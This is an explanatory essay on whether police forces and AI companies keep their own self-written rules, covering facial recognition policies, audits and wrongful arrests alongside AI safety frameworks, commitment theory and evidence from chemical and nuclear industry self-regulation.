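# Self-written rules for AI: how well police forces, agencies and AI companies have kept their own policies

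## What a self-written rule is and what can become of it

Police forces, government agencies and AI companies have often adopted a powerful technology before any statute limited it, and many of them wrote their own limits. A self-written rule is a limit that an organisation sets on its own use or development of a technology and can later change. Examples include police policies on facial recognition and AI companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous abilities in a company's models to safeguards.

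Detectives in the New York City Police Department (NYPD) can use software to try to identify a person from their face in a security video. The department's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), requires them to treat a possible match as "an investigative lead only" and to have other evidence that the person committed the crime before making an arrest.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promises to hold back certain models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. For example, this applies to a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon.

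Both rules apply at an awkward moment for their authors, when the detective has a name or the company has a finished product. In both cases the author also judges whether it has met the condition and can rewrite it. At Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the board approves them. Some rules also contain an escape clause, which lets the author relax the rule under stated conditions. For instance, the NYPD bars searches of photos from outside its own database unless three senior officials approve one in a specific case.

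### How the technologies work

A facial recognition search starts with a photo of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a still from a camera near the crime. At the NYPD, a detective sends it with a case number to specially trained investigators. Their software compares the face with a database of arrest and parole photographs and produces a pool of possible matches. An investigator then compares each candidate with the probe image by eye, including the ears, scars and hairline. Other investigators review the chosen match, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. The detective then receives a report with a notice that the match alone is not probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest.

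The search finds people who resemble the person in the probe image. If that person has never been arrested in New York, they are not in the database and every candidate is the wrong person. The corroboration rule guards against mistaking one of those candidates for the person in the image.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. According to *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, the system deletes a face at once if it matches nobody on the list. If there is a possible match, an officer decides whether to approach the person. Ten forces in England and Wales had used the technique by December 2025. British police also routinely search for faces after the event, running more than 25,000 searches a month on the national police database alone. A policy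 on these searches mostly limits what officers do with a match, while a policy on live scanning must also cover who goes on the watchlist and where police may place the cameras.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The company starts with a harm it wants to prevent and works out what ability a model would need to contribute to it. OpenAI considers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tests its models for the relevant abilities. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory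 group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is hard. In a post explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such doubtful cases. Still, outsiders checking whether a company broke its rule often have to start from the company's own interpretation of ambiguous tests. A detective also has some room to interpret "corroborating evidence", but a judge may eventually review the arrest.

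### Why organisations wrote the rules themselves

*Facial Recognition Technology and Law Enforcement* (Santamaria, 2020), a Congressional Research Service analysis, found no overarching federal framework for the technology in the United States, though some federal statutes touch on it. Almost six years later, *Facial Recognition Technology* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), written for the same service, still listed disclosure and testing requirements among the things Congress might consider. Fifteen states limit or ban some police uses, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*, but many places have no such statute.

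Police use of face recognition had meanwhile spread widely. Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), which drew on more than 100 public records requests, found that more than half of American adults were in face databases that police could search. Its lead author, Clare Garvie, told HuffPost in *Your Face Is Probably In A Police Facial Recognition Database* (2016) that the public had to rely on each department to decide whether to control itself. Elected officials had approved the policy in one department out of 52.

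British police had a legal basis for using live facial recognition, but it was scattered across several sources. They relied on common-law powers, which come from court decisions rather than acts of Parliament, on general laws covering equality, human rights and data protection, and on police guidance. The Home Office gave the example of a resident of Croydon, in south London, who wanted to understand the legal basis for its use on the local high street. That person would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's own policy and assessments.

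AI companies wrote their rules even earlier relative to the law. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later required developers of the most advanced models to write and publish such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' documents as a foundation for those laws.

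### What can become of a rule

A self-authored rule can have any of six outcomes, and one rule may go through several of them over the years.

- Kept through a costly test: an occasion came on which keeping the rule would cost its author money, time, cases or competitive position, and the author kept it anyway.
- Never tested: no such occasion has come.
- Drift: practice departs from the rule while the text stays the same.
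- Open revision: the author changes the text with notice, a record of the change and a stated reason.
- Quiet revision: the author changes or removes the text without notice, or with a notice that omits the change that matters.
- Replaced by law: a legislature takes over the limit, or part of it.

The situations that make a rule hard to follow differ from rule to rule. A detective who has a match, two witnesses and a fingerprint loses nothing by following the corroboration rule. The rule is tested when the match is the only lead and the investigation will stall unless the detective acts on it. An AI company's rule is tested when a model is ready before its safeguards are and a competitor is about to release something similar. For this situation, some frameworks have included a commitment to pause training or release until the required safeguards are ready. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic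 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by late November 2026. But unless the company's written rule called for a pause, pausing is not evidence that the company kept the rule.

An untested rule is easy to mistake for a durable one because its record of compliance looks perfect. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be committed to its rule or to drop it once following it hurts its business. Until that happens, both kinds of company follow the rule, so years of compliance leave the odds that the company is committed at one to one. Now suppose following the rule does hurt the business, and that a committed company would still keep it nine times in ten and an uncommitted one three times in ten (the figures are invented). If the company keeps the rule, the odds triple to three to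 one, and the observer's confidence that it is committed rises from 50% to 75%.

OpenAI's framework was untested in this way for some time. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had so far not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. By that account, the company had not yet faced the choice the framework was written for, so its clean record up to then could not show how it would choose.

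Keeping a rule can require work before the rule is tested. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, so that they would be in place when a model required them. If so, the company spent engineering time early, which made the rule easier to keep when the test came. But this is Anthropic's own account of its motives, and a company might have built the same filters for other reasons.

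Revision needs similar care. A policy on a fast-moving technology will contain mistakes, and an author who never corrects them may have stopped reading the policy. Between the draft and final versions of its policy, the NYPD deleted a statement that facial recognition software does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. It logged the deletion, explained that public comments had pointed to the lack of standard definitions, and did not weaken the limits on detectives.

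Other changes move a limit, in either direction. Anthropic recorded two in its 2026 change log. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of its risk reports. In July it narrowed the group of employees guaranteed to see those reports without redactions from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some of the material. The April change strengthened outside scrutiny and the July change weakened internal scrutiny, but readers can find both and dispute the reasons. The direction of a revision therefore matters, as do its timing and whether the author announced it. If an author loosens a limit just before it would have become hard to keep, the limit has in effect failed, even if the change is well documented.

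Law can replace a self-written rule to different degrees, and Britain is heading for a fairly full replacement. The government announced in November, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), that it intends to legislate and create an independent oversight body. That body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using facial recognition, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The bill had not yet reached Parliament in mid-November, when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) appeared, so the older arrangements stand for now.

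A lighter form of regulation sets requirements for the policy but lets the organization keep writing it. The NYPD revised its policy in February 2026 to comply with an amended city law on surveillance technology, but the department still wrote the policy and its senior officials still grant the exceptions. The American state laws on AI frameworks work in much the same way. They require a company to publish a framework but leave much of the content to the company. Such rules are partly self-written, and it remains unclear whether the organizations that wrote them keep them.

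### What kinds of evidence there are

No single source can identify all six outcomes. Comparing two versions of a policy won't reveal drift, because the text has not changed, and an auditor who checks cases against the current version may never notice that last year's was stricter. An organization's statements about its own conduct are a starting point at best. The NYPD states in its policy that it has never arrested anyone solely on facial recognition results, and only case files or court records could confirm or refute that.

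The evidence also differs between police forces and AI companies. A wrongful arrest gives someone a reason to sue, and a lawsuit can force the police to make records public. A company that releases a model with weak safeguards may harm no identifiable person, so outsiders depend more on what the company publishes.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory, and statistics from older industries | Why would an author keep a rule it could repeal, and how often have others done so? | Incentives in chemicals or finance may differ from those in policing or AI |
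| Audits | How often did practice match the text across many cases? | Auditors depend on the records that the organisation kept |
| Court cases and settlements | What exactly happened in one case, and what did the organisation have to change? | Cases reach court because something went wrong, so they give no rate of failure |
| Comparison of successive texts | What did the author change, when, and with what notice? | The texts do not reveal practice |
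| Outside scoring | How do several organisations' policies compare on one yardstick? | Scorers mostly see what the organisations publish |
| Case reports | What did an author do when a costly test came? | There are few of them, and the author is often the narrator |

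## Why an organisation would keep a rule it can repeal: theory and evidence from older industries

An organisation that can repeal its own rule can do so as soon as the rule works against it, so other people have reason to doubt the rule from the start. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both know that the prisoner will gain nothing by keeping the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that would invite blackmail, or to do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. The promise then becomes believable because the kidnapper can reveal the secret if the prisoner breaks it.

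Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can have the same problem even if it only wants what is best for its citizens. Suppose it announces that it won't build flood defences on a certain plain, because it would rather nobody lived there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Kydland and Prescott recommended making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example with a two-year delay before new rules of economic policy take effect.

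An AI company's pause commitment can be time-inconsistent too, even if the people who wrote it were sincere. When the company writes it, a dangerous model may be years away. The company gives up little by making the promise, which may attract cautious staff, reassure customers or persuade legislators that they needn't act. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has already had most of those benefits, and keeping the promise mainly means accepting a delay.

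### Keep, breach or amend

Suppose a rule now conflicts with what the organisation that wrote it wants to do. The organisation can follow the rule and accept a loss *c*, such as a late product or an investigation that goes nowhere. It can also break the rule without changing the text. It then loses *r* if someone finds out, which happens with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is *pr*. Finally, it can amend the rule and accept a loss *a*, which includes the work of getting the change approved and any criticism that follows. An organisation that cares only about these losses will follow the rule only if *c* is smaller than both *pr* and *a*.

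The table below works through three situations with invented figures.

| Situation | Keep (*c*) | Breach (*p* × *r*) | Amend (*a*) | Cheapest option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak detection, easy amendment | 10 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 8 | Breach |
| Strong detection, easy amendment | 10 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 8 | Amend |
| Strong detection, costly amendment | 10 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 15 | Keep |

At first, the organisation breaks the rule and leaves it on the website. With a 20% chance of discovery and a fine of 30, breach has an expected cost of 6, compared with 8 for rewriting the rule and 10 for obeying it. When auditors raise the chance of discovery to 80%, breach becomes the most expensive option, so the organisation rewrites the rule, which is cheaper than obeying it. The switch from breach to amendment happens once the chance of discovery passes about 27% (8 divided by 30). Beyond that point,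 neither better auditing nor a larger fine changes the organisation's choice. It starts keeping the rule only when amendment also costs more than compliance.

So audits alone can lead an organisation to weaken a rule instead of breaking it. That may still be an improvement, since the public can read the weaker rule and object to it. Making a rule hard to change also fails on its own. If *a* rises to 15 while detection stays at 20%, breaking the rule still carries a loss of only 6, and the result is drift.

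How much an amendment harms the rule's author depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Say that 3 of the 15 units are internal work and the other 12 are public criticism. If an unannounced edit has only a one in four chance of being discovered, its expected total is 3 + 12/4 = 6 units, which is less than the total for keeping the rule. Even if discovery doubled the criticism, the expected total would be 9, and the author would still prefer to make the edit quietly. The third row of the table holds only if someone compares the old text with the new one.

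Competitors affect *c*, the cost of keeping the rule. Suppose a delay costs an AI company 10 when its rivals observe the same rule and are delayed too. If one rival is free to release, customers leave and the company loses another 8. Keeping the rule then costs 18, more than the 15 it would cost to amend it. Each company might have kept the rule if the others had, but all of them end up amending it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) attributes the difficulty to the fact that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails, which gives an individual firm a reason to leave the effort to others. *Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of the chemical industry, similarly suggested that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on forcing the rest to comply.

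An escape clause tied to a rival's conduct, the kind that follows from Anthropic's argument about competition, lets a company change its rule with almost no penalty just when the rule is hardest to keep. A company that expects to give way when a rival does is more candid if it says so in advance, but its promise then depends on what the least careful competitor does.

### What the model predicts, and what it leaves out

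Five features should make a rule more likely to last:

- Detection: people who don't answer to the author can find out what it did, and can see when the text changes.
- Penalty: something happens to the author after a discovery, such as a lost lawsuit, a lost contract or a dismissal.
- Cost of amendment: the author needs someone else's consent, has to wait, or has to defend the change in public.
- Precision of the trigger: an outsider can tell whether the rule applied on a given day. With a vague trigger, the author can answer a complaint by disputing that the rule applied, so *p* falls even if everyone knows the facts.
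- Independence from rivals: keeping the rule costs about the same whatever competitors do.

The model assumes that an author weighs only its own costs, but real authors often believe in their rules. Conviction can be added as a further cost of 5 for breaching or amending the rule. In the first row of the table, where detection is weak, breach then costs 11, amendment costs 13 and keeping the rule costs 10, the least of the three. A sincere author can therefore keep a rule that nobody enforces. But outsiders can't observe this conviction, and it may disappear when new leaders arrive or when the old ones decide that the rule no longer prevents harm.

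Professional norms can also make it harder for an organisation to break its own rules, as when an engineer refuses to sign off an unfinished test or a forensic examiner won't overstate a match. But norms can work against a rule too, as in a detective squad that admires arrests and regards paperwork as an obstacle.

An organisation rarely knows *c*, the cost of following a rule, when it writes the rule. A safeguard that looked easy to build may take two years, or may turn out not to work. If the rule is very hard to amend, the organisation is then stuck with a mistake, which is why Kydland and Prescott made an exception for emergencies.

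### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

Researchers have tested some of these predictions most thoroughly on American chemical companies. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they have emerged only in industries that the public and government distrust or regard as inherently unsafe.

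*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme that scores badly on most of the five features. It had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, but no emission limits. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so in principle a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent in a form signed by the chief executive. A board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and antitrust law limited its power to punish members in other ways.

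Scholars disagreed about whether this would work. Many economists expected dirty firms to join for the reputation and then do little. Others thought that embarrassment in front of fellow chief executives, new professional values and the exchange of practical advice would be enough. King and Lenox tested the two views on federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They compared the firms that took part, about 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, with the rest of the industry.

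They first weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured the gap between predicted and actual emissions. Firms with higher emissions relative to the prediction were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also closed the gap slightly more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

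In a before-and-after comparison, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to non-members.

The results are hard to interpret because firms chose whether to join. Members may have been the firms with the hardest clean-up problems, or they may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. To account for lasting differences like these, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. The estimated effect on relative improvement was still negative but no longer statistically significant. However, few firms joined or left during the period, and this estimate depends only on those that did. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme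 had no benefit than that it did harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed self-selection using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join but wouldn't themselves change pollution at the plant in question. One was the situation of the firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but the pressure doesn't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Another was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Using this method, they found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so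 the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers, used a somewhat smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. Its average estimate was not statistically significant, and the likely range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Simple comparisons that ignored self-selection had shown a much larger gap between members and non-members, which means much of that gap came from the kind of firm that joined. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another in the same firm, which won't always be true. Neither version found a sizeable benefit. In the working paper's plant-level results, only about 1% of participating plants showed a statistically significant reduction because of the programme.

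The programme looks better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that taking part reduced members' accidents. This fits the model if a safety rule is cheaper to keep than a pollution rule. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its own workers, while the harm from a toxic release falls mostly on other people. The same firms may therefore have kept the safety rules in this weak code because those rules served them.

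### Adding outside inspectors

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to obtain third-party certification, a change that comes close to an experiment on the effect of detection. King had argued for this kind of change, and wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

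*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years, and the average effect was again insignificant. Neither result proves that the effect was zero, particularly for accidents, which are rare and so hard to study statistically. Self-selection is a problem here too. The 2019 study adjusts for firms' decisions to join, but a comparison over time still assumes that members and non-members would otherwise have followed similar trends.

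The likeliest explanation, I would have thought, lies in the wording of the code.

A certifier can confirm that a company has a pollution programme, a manager in charge of it and a set of targets. If the company chose the targets itself, it can pass the audit without cutting its emissions. Better detection helps little when the rule doesn't define a breach.

### When companies follow through on promises to police themselves

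The evidence so far concerns a single programme. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American facilities in many industries that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to go on to comply better with the law when regulators watched them closely, and when regulators watched their competitors closely too. Both findings fit the model, since watching a facility raises the chance of discovery, and watching its competitors makes it less likely that a rival gains by cutting corners.

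They also found that facilities followed through more often when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, which penalties alone can't explain. Short and Toffel think that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine a company's own motivation to do the right thing. Another possible explanation is that a threat draws in companies that only want to make it go away, while companies that volunteer without one are more likely to mean it. Either way, a promise made to head off imminent regulation deserves more suspicion than one made without that pressure.

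Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their promises. A companion paper, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The effect was strong among facilities with clean records, but the paper found no evidence of it among those with poor ones.

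These studies have their own selection problem. Facilities decide whether to make a promise, and a manager who is already planning improvements has more reason to make one. Regulators also tend to watch the facilities where they expect trouble, and they find more violations where they look harder. So the results are better evidence about which promises to believe than about how much good a promise does.

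### INPO: inspection by competitors' staff

The American nuclear industry is the standard example of self-regulation that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO a surprising success in his history of it, *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities were hostages in the sense that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others.

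INPO has no legal authority over its members. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months against standards that went beyond the legal minimum. The evaluators include people on loan from other utilities, who can recognise a badly run control room. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates among the ways it holds operators to account. Chief executives are closely involved, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's influence to their participation and to harsh but private reviews, rather than fines or public embarrassment.

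The grades have financial consequences through insurance. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, goes further and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law that makes reactor operators share the cost of a major accident at any of their plants. A utility that tolerates carelessness by another operator is therefore risking its own money.

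The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government regulator, backed up INPO's oversight with its own inspections and the power to shut a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. This was rare. When GAO asked NRC staff for examples of using INPO's evaluations for oversight, they couldn't name any. But the NRC's inspectors at each plant did have to read the evaluations and check that the utility had reported any significant safety issue, so a manager who ignored INPO could expect the NRC to find out.

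In the model's terms, a utility that breaks INPO's standards is likely to be caught and faces real penalties, and no utility can rewrite the standards alone. Compliance was also relatively cheap. King and Lenox note that government regulation had reduced competition among utilities, so a careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one. A well-maintained reactor also runs for more of the year and so earns more.

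INPO's supporters cite impressive figures. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a typical American reactor went from producing 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to about 91%, and from seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. But nearly every utility joined at the same time, so there is no comparison group, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out for concentrated industries in general. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed, any of which could explain part of the improvement. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a reactor can run all year with a serious hidden fault.

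INPO's reports aren't public, which may make plant managers more candid with inspectors but leaves outsiders unable to check whether the system works. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

### How far the older industries are a guide

Researchers could discover that Responsible Care wasn't working only because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions every year, by chemical and by weight. King and Lenox warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable record exists of how often detectives corroborate a facial recognition match, or of how much risk an AI company accepts when it releases a model.

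These studies also tested only whether firms followed their industry's code, not whether they changed it, because a single chemical company or utility couldn't rewrite the code. The results bear on detection, penalties and precision, but provide little evidence about what a company loses by amending a rule. An AI company can rewrite its own framework, so if the model is right, close scrutiny should produce more revisions there than at a chemical firm.

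AI companies resemble nuclear utilities in being few, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill made the same point about oil companies, arguing that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its lowest-performing members (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). But the nuclear utilities acted after an accident had shown them the danger, and they weren't racing each other to market. Shared danger is a weaker reason for restraint when competitors can take a careful company's customers within weeks.

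Police forces face no such rivals. Their difficulty is that the officers burdened by a rule can't change it. A detective whose only lead is a face match has to do the extra work of looking for more evidence, but has no power to amend the department's policy. The detective can only keep the rule or break it, and that choice depends heavily on whether a supervisor or an auditor ever looks at the file.

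## Audits of police forces against their own facial recognition policies

In 2016, hardly any American police agency was checking how its officers used facial recognition. Georgetown Law requested records from agencies around the country and identified 52 that were using the technology or had used it. Four had published a use policy. Nine said they logged searches and audited them for misuse, but only one of the nine, the Michigan State Police, provided documents showing that its audits took place.

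The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida may have run the busiest facial recognition system in the country, with about 8,000 searches a month from more than 240 agencies. Its written procedures described mobile searches as "logged and subject to audit". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which used the system, told the researchers that Pinellas did the auditing. But the Pinellas sheriff told them in an interview, "We don't police our users."

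The survey found that few agencies checked whether officers followed the rules, but it could not measure how often officers broke them. Two of the largest forces gave the researchers almost no information. The NYPD refused their request. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) replied that it had no relevant records, although its own news releases and annual reports had described at least three facial recognition projects over ten years. Outsiders have since examined both forces more closely.

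### Los Angeles: complete forms, unverified results

LAPD detectives began searching Los Angeles County's database of booking photographs in 2009. By the time the department adopted its own policy in January 2021, the Los Angeles Times had reported some 30,000 uses of facial recognition, a claim officials had steadfastly denied, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD has compliance issues; other departments move ahead with facial recognition*. County rules already barred detectives from arresting someone on a match alone. The new policy repeated that limit, required a short form for every search and banned certain images, including sketches and footage from officers' body cameras. The commission that oversees the department then asked its inspector general to check whether officers were complying.

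The *Review of the Department's Use of Photo Comparison Technology* (2022), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, covered a random sample of 77 of the 380 searches that the LAPD ran in the second quarter of 2021, plus six searches of other California counties' databases. It applied nine tests, such as whether the user had attended the required training and whether the form included a case number. The LAPD scored 100% on eight tests and 93% on the other, which checked whether a form existed. Five of the six missing forms belonged to one employee on injury leave, who later filled them in. A follow-up sample of 25 searches from the end of the year produced no failures.

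The inspectors couldn't test the two rules that matter most to a wrongly identified person. The form didn't record where an image came from, so they couldn't tell whether detectives had used a banned source, which state law also prohibited at the time. It also didn't record what a detective did with a match. A detective could tick a box to report that the comparison "led to additional investigation" without describing the investigation. LAPD staff recorded 391 times in 2021 that a search had helped to identify a suspect, but the forms didn't show what other evidence supported those identifications. The department also had no procedure for counting people officers had stopped or arrested because of a false match.

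The audit is good evidence that the LAPD filled in the forms its policy required, but very little evidence about whether detectives corroborated each match. A form takes a few minutes to fill in, while finding a second piece of evidence may take days or lead nowhere. The inspector general recommended that detectives record the source of each image and the evidence that corroborated each match, so that a later auditor could check both.

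The department had also reviewed all 380 searches itself, found 30 without a form, and temporarily suspended two employees' access to the system. It discovered that the case-management software saved only one form per case, so a second search erased the record of the first, and a detective who had followed the rule could appear to have ignored it. The department had fixed this by June 2022.

The inspectors drew their sample from the county's log, which does not record searches that officers run on other systems. In November 2020, for example, the LAPD learned that 15 employees had free trial accounts with Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition company, after attending a training event. Eight of them had run a total of 18 searches for police work, all before the 2021 policy. The LAPD prohibited such outside software the same day and blocked the company's website on its computers.

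### Arrests without corroboration

For *Arrested by AI* (2025), Washington Post reporters identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 departments gave too little detail for the reporters to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Among the other 23, the reporters found 15 departments, in 12 states, that had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this violated the department's own policy.

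Fifteen of the 23 departments made at least one such arrest, but we can't infer from this what share of arrests broke the rule. A large force with hundreds of careful arrests and one careless one would count the same as a force that never corroborated anything. Still, judging by the files, some officers treated a match as more than a lead. One report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In Florence, Kentucky, police made four arrests without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor defended leaving such identifications to officers' common sense. One of the four people pleaded guilty, so an arrest that breaks the rule can still catch the right person.

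The rule failed under pressure in the case of Christopher Gatlin. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. The detective had studied the video, visited homeless shelters and repeatedly called the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Months later, the detective ran a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask. St. Louis's policy warned that the results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision", but the detective had no other lead, so following the policy probably meant leaving the case unsolved.

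The detectives instead showed the victim Gatlin's photograph, but he at first pointed to another man. One officer encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and the victim then chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge ruled the identification inadmissible after watching the video of it, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. The lead detective agreed in court that the procedure was not a reliable way to identify someone.

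Police often treat a witness's choice from a photo line-up as the required corroboration for a facial recognition match. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that this can effectively trick the witness, because the software has picked out someone who closely resembles the culprit. In an invented example, witnesses choose the culprit six times in ten when the culprit is in the line-up, and choose an ordinary innocent suspect one time in ten. A choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, so a detective who began with even odds should be 86% confident. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses choose five times in ten, the odds are multiplied by only 1.2 and the detective should be 55% confident, although the case file would record a positive identification either way.

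New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up. A woman had reported that a delivery man exposed himself to her in Manhattan. The report on the search described Williams as only a "possible match" and included a warning that this was "not probable cause to arrest", according to a New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Investigators then put his picture in a line-up of six, and the woman chose it. Campaigners said he was driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn at the time of the offence, according to ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*. Prosecutors dismissed the case that July.

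An NYPD spokesman said that the arrest did not rest solely on facial recognition, but also on the victim's identification, Williams's employment at Amazon and his questioning by police. K97 FM's *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed After NYPD Facial Recognition Error* (2025) reports that the spokesman also confirmed that detectives had never contacted Amazon to identify the delivery driver. The NYPD policy requires "other corroborating evidence" without specifying whether a line-up counts. On a generous reading, the detectives followed the rule and the department's statement that it has never arrested anyone solely on a match remains true, but a rule read that way does little to prevent a wrongful arrest.

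Corroboration also protects people from mistakes unrelated to the software. In Miami, a search correctly identified Jason Vernau from a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had been cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud. The Post reported that police never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction, and he spent three days in jail.

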